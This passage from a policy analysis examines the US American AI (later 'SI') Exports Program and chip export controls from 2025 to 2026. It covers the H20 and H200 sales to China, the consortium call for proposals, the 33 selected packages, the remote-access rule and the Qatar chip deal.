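The plan called for both more exports and stricter controls. The two are compatible in principle, because the United States can sell to friendly countries and refuse China. Sacks and Kratsios both said the best chips should not go to China. But chips sold to one country can end up in another, and the U.S. government was about to let Nvidia sell to China directly.

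Chatham House cited a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips into China in the three months after Trump tightened export controls.

Sacks thought people exaggerated the danger of chip smuggling. In *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*, Combs quoted him complaining at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania in July that stories about it made chips sound like "diamonds in a briefcase". Sacks said the chips were really parts of mainframe computers and that inspectors could easily keep track of them. Kratsios used nearly the same image at CSIS two weeks later, saying that a rack of AI chips weighs tons, so somebody can visit the data centre and count the racks to check that they are still there.

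He took more seriously the danger that a Chinese company would use the chips remotely without moving them, perhaps through a front company. His solution would require data centre operators to check who their customers were, as banks do, and have somebody monitor the size of the jobs running on the machines. Small jobs for a Chinese app did not worry him much. Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, and he thought a run that large would be easy to spot.

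Counting racks should work for a large data centre that has declared its chips, but it does nothing about chips that never reach one, such as those in the small orders Anthropic had warned about in March. It also requires inspectors, and Kratsios conceded that a shortage of resources could undermine even the best controls.

The customer checks and monitoring are sensible, but in July 2025 they were not yet terms of sale. Allen noted that the administration still had to give exporters guidance to replace the diffusion rule's safeguards, and the export order left each consortium to propose its own safeguards. Monitoring would also need a definition of a large training run. In the same interview, Kratsios dismissed Biden's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as a number from "thin air" that models had already passed. Any replacement would need regular updating for the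 same reason.

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 did more damage to the administration's case. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules. The administration began requiring licences for it earlier in 2025, then reversed course in mid-July, about a week before the plan came out. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reported Nvidia's statement that the government had assured the company it would grant licences. Lutnick linked the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth minerals.

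Sacks defended the reversal of chip curbs on China with his usual argument that the sales would take business from Huawei without giving China the latest chips (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025).

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected within days. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies were mass-producing. Twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick on 28 July. Their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), called the decision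 a "strategic misstep" and the H20 a potent accelerator of China's most advanced AI.

Sacks and Moolenaar could both be right about the chip, because Sacks compared it with Nvidia's best chip and Moolenaar compared it with China's. Moolenaar's comparison is more useful for judging how much the sales would help Chinese developers, because China's best chip is what they could have bought instead. Sacks could still answer that the help was worth giving if it slowed Huawei down, but he would be betting that slowing Huawei would outweigh the help to Chinese developers.

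When Allen asked about the H20, Kratsios said the sales were not a "free-for-all", because BIS would weigh the costs and benefits of each licence application. Commerce told The National (2025) much the same, and pointed out that Biden had never restricted the H20. But if Nvidia's statement was accurate, the government had promised the licences before it reviewed the applications. Trump then agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief said in late August that the government expected its share but had not yet published a regulation.

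Gertz wrote in the CNAS commentary that, after the H20 reversal, many allies were asking what the American strategy on chip controls was. Kratsios's assurances about licences did not resolve that question. An ally such as the Netherlands or Japan, under pressure from Pillar III to give up sales to China, could reasonably ask whether Washington would let American sales there resume once Beijing offered something in return.

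## How far the programme followed the plan, October 2025 to December 2026

The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025. The executive order had given Lutnick 90 days, ending that month, to "establish and implement" it, but Commerce had only established it by then. According to MeriTalk, the department's International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports, opened AIexports.gov and said it would create an "integrated American AI export team", supported by trade officers and ambassadors abroad. Commerce also asked the public how the programme should work, but it did not yet invite companies to apply.

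In December, CNAS (2025) recommended spending public money on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver by itself. It advised Commerce to focus on "swing markets", countries where companies might invest too little given the countries' strategic importance.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios expanded on his idea of including local technology companies by announcing an initiative to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the packages. The July documents had not given such companies a defined role, though they had not excluded them.

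### The terms of the call for proposals

Companies could apply from 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order. Borman had expected the last proposals by 19 January. The application period ended on 30 June, within the order's 90-day limit.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) was for standing teams of companies that could offer foreign buyers all five layers of the stack. A team had to name at least one target country or regional bloc, but it did not need a buyer. Its "anchor member", an American company with no foreign parent, had to submit the proposal and deal with the government. The biggest supplier by value in each layer also had to belong to the team.

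The order had not defined what made a package American, and the call set different criteria for different layers. A "country of concern" is one listed in the 2026 defence authorisation act, such as China.

| Layer | Basic condition | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | At least 51% American content by value | Commerce may accept less, or allow a foreign company to be the biggest supplier in a package for its own country |
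| Data, security and applications | No supplier based in or controlled by a country of concern | None |
| Models | Owner at least 51% American, with no control by a country of concern | A foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys and supports it, or a foreign company's model in a package for its own country |

Commerce treated the 51% test for American hardware content as a presumption. A consortium that made reasonable efforts to reach 51% would normally satisfy the content requirement, and one that fell short could still win approval. A strict test could have disqualified many of the packages that buyers most wanted, because American content means value from manufacturing in the United States, and TSMC has made most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

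The rules put Kratsios's announcement in India into effect through the foreign companies in the exceptions column, called "National Champion Enterprises". A French developer, for example, could supply the model in a package for France, but it could not be the national champion in a package for Morocco. Lutnick would have to find that including the company served the American national interest, and the call reserves such findings for "exceptional cases". Local companies can supply data services, security or applications without such a finding. This partly provides the sovereignty Kratsios had promised in Incheon, although foreign control of the chips or the model still depends on Washington's permission.

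The exception for open-weight models may be more useful. An American company could build a package around a European open-weight model and sell it anywhere, but it could not use a Chinese one, even though Withers judged Chinese open-weight models to be ahead of American ones in 2025.

Under the call, applicants described their own security measures and named the American cybersecurity standards, or "comparable frameworks", that those measures would meet. Commerce would consider this when judging proposals, but the call did not restore the plan's idea of security requirements approved by the United States. Such standards help protect a hospital's data or a model's weights from theft, but they do little to stop chip smuggling or to prevent a data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company. Commerce continued to rely on export licences for those risks.

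The programme did not restore the plan's alliance either. Target countries did not have to adopt American export controls or promise not to backfill. Commerce said it would favour markets with proven demand where American help could sway a choice between technology from America and technology from a country of concern. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* presents the State Department's Pax Silica agreements on economic security, also launched in 2025, as a companion to the exports programme. Those agreements may be the closest equivalent to the plan's alliance, but a consortium's target country did not have to sign one.

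The call also settled Borman's question about licences. A selected package still needs them, though Commerce may review its applications sooner. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan, diplomatic help or a customer. A package will receive "one or more" of the benefits if officials think that is in the national interest.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

By the deadline, companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The agency said it would review each one against the published criteria, and that Lutnick would make the final decisions after consulting other departments.

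Commerce had promised to consider proposals as they came in, check each for completeness within 14 business days and then decide within 60 days. A consortium that applied on the last day should therefore have had an answer by about 20 September. Commerce announced its first selections all together on 16 November, about eight weeks later, by which time any company that had applied in early April had waited seven months.

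The programme selected 33 packages. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counted 19 companies leading them, several of which lead more than one. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake, and Armada, a smaller San Francisco business that describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" (Armada, 2026).

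Commerce had set no limit on the number of packages and no scoring formula, and had said it would approve every proposal it found to be in the national interest. "Priority" is therefore a weaker benefit than it sounds. A selected consortium may get ahead of companies outside the programme, but it has no advantage over the 32 other packages, some of which will compete for the same customers.

American trade officers will now present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu", according to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026). The selected groups also get help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, faster export-control reviews, and priority when Commerce refers them to the federal lenders. ITA said in October 2025 that EDAG would support approved packages, and EDAG first met four months before any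 packages were approved.

Salesforce, which sells business software, provides the most detailed example of what the programme offers. Its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's existing cloud system. Its subsidiary Informatica handles the data, and its Agentforce platform runs AI agents on models from Salesforce and other developers. The package meets the five-layer requirement because the order counted cloud services as part of the first layer. A foreign ministry could buy the whole stack without importing chips or building a data centre. That is very different from the Gulf campuses of May 2025 but fairly close to the ready-made service Kratsios had described at CSIS.

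Commerce announced a second route at the same time. From 30 November, companies could apply as an "on-demand" consortium formed for one foreign deal. According to the programme's website, such a consortium needs to cover only the layers the deal requires. This is the programme's clearest departure from its founding documents. The plan called for full-stack packages, and the order required every proposal to contain all five layers.

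The change is also sensible, because a country that already has a data centre may want only models and applications. Kratsios had spoken of modular packages in 2025. But the case for federal help rested partly on the idea that foreign buyers could not assemble a stack themselves. That argument is weaker for a buyer who knows exactly which two layers are missing, since such a buyer is closer to the American technology chief in Kratsios's comparison than to the minister.

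Selection does not give a company an export contract, and neither Stan nor the Free Press Journal reported a signed sale or a federal loan under the programme. The first packages were chosen only in mid-November, so the lack of reported sales or loans is not yet a sign of failure. Sixteen months after the order, the programme had selected sellers, but its effect on buyers was still unknown.

### From AI to SI

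By the time Commerce chose the packages, the programme had a new name, the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Trump ordered the change in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, under which agencies use "SI" in place of "AI". Nextgov reported in October 2026 that the State Department had ordered the new wording in all its official communications. The National AI Center, the International Trade Administration's intake office for proposals, became the *National SI Center* (2026).

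The government now uses "superintelligence" for everything it previously called AI, including Salesforce's customer service software, whereas researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. The new name did not change the programme's five layers or its legal basis, and the programme still carries out Executive Order 14320.

### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

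Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raised this objection in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* in June, while the application window was open. They accepted the strategic reasoning behind the programme but worried that Commerce would use it to approve deals the industry would have pursued without help, and then take credit for them. They wanted the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft, using federal support to change what companies do.

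The November selections give them some support. Microsoft and IBM are already well known to foreign governments, and Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. The call for proposals did not require applicants to show that a sale depended on federal help. It did favour markets where American help could sway the buyer, in line with CNAS's recommendation to target swing markets. But it also favoured markets with "demonstrated demand", which companies have the best reason to enter without help.

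The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece supporting the programme, offered a partial answer. It conceded that American export promotion has a "checkered record" and that well-connected interests have too often captured it, but argued that a country's relationship with Chinese suppliers deepens over time and becomes more expensive to leave. On this view, federal help that only brings a sale forward by two years could still matter if a Chinese company would have won the customer in the meantime. The piece also praised the programme for requiring data pipelines, because many AI projects disappoint when an organisation has not put its data in order first.

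Officials have mostly asserted the benefit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Kratsios, who still directed OSTP, said the new phase would "unlock global markets" for American companies. This assumes that those companies could not already sell in these markets. That may have been true for buyers such as a poor country's tax office that needs a loan, but it was not true for most of Microsoft's customers.

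The second route could make this problem worse, because a company can bring Commerce a deal that it has almost closed. It could also make the problem easier to measure. An on-demand application concerns a specific customer, which a pre-set package lacks, so Commerce could require the company to explain what would happen without the loan or the ambassador's visit.

### Export controls after the plan

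Pillar III had paired the export programme with tighter controls, but the administration first loosened one of the most important controls. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is older than the GB300s promised to the Gulf but much more powerful than the H20, the chip that had caused the dispute in July. On 13 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if the exporter met certain security requirements.

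China was still not getting America's best chips, but an ally under pressure to give up its own sales to China could now cite a bigger American exception than the H20.

Controls on models also changed abruptly. In June 2026 the government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, and restored it 18 days later. An analysis in Lawfare the following month argued that the government alternates between strict and lax rules because strict controls cost the companies the United States depends on for its lead billions of dollars in lost Chinese sales. It considered this a deeper cause of the swings than Trump's inconsistency.

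For a foreign buyer, those 18 days are better evidence about sovereignty than any promise made in 2025. A ministry that runs public services on a closed American model has to consider that Washington could withdraw the model at short notice.

The main tightening of export controls came on 15 November 2026, the day before Commerce named the 33 packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, but the company could rent them in somebody else's data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) was meant to restrict such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Data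 centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

Exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. This requirement is close to the customer checks Kratsios proposed at CSIS in July 2025. The rule's summary does not include Pillar III's proposals on location verification and chipmaking sub-systems. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, similar to Pillar III's threats to allies.

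The plan may not have been the immediate cause of the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the push came from outside the Commerce Department.

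The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which BIS had said 18 months earlier it would stop enforcing. The replacement is much narrower. It adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. India and Poland, which were both in Biden's middle tier, are not on the list, and the rule sets no national caps.

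In those five countries, the rule favours export programme packages in which the American supplier keeps the hardware, and works against buyers who want to own it. Companies with their headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they report on their chips. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Brazil without a licence under this provision, while a Brazilian company would need one for the same chips. The rule also makes faster licence reviews more useful, since a consortium selling chips to the Brazilian company would now have to wait for a licence.

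### The Qatar deal

A week after the selections, Commerce announced a large chip deal that it did not present as part of the programme. Under the agreement with Qatar's government, the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. QAI's share is a third, compared with a fifth for G42 in the draft Emirati agreement of May 2025.

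Commerce said the deal contains rigorous security requirements, like its earlier deals with countries in the region. The requirements cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department described them only in outline, so outsiders still cannot judge how strict they are.

Qatar had good reason to negotiate directly. It can pay for its own chips, so it does not need the federal lenders. Its main obstacle is the export licence, and the programme can offer a consortium a faster review of its application but cannot promise approval. By negotiating directly, Qatar's government obtained a commitment from Commerce to authorise the exports, up to a stated number, for two years.
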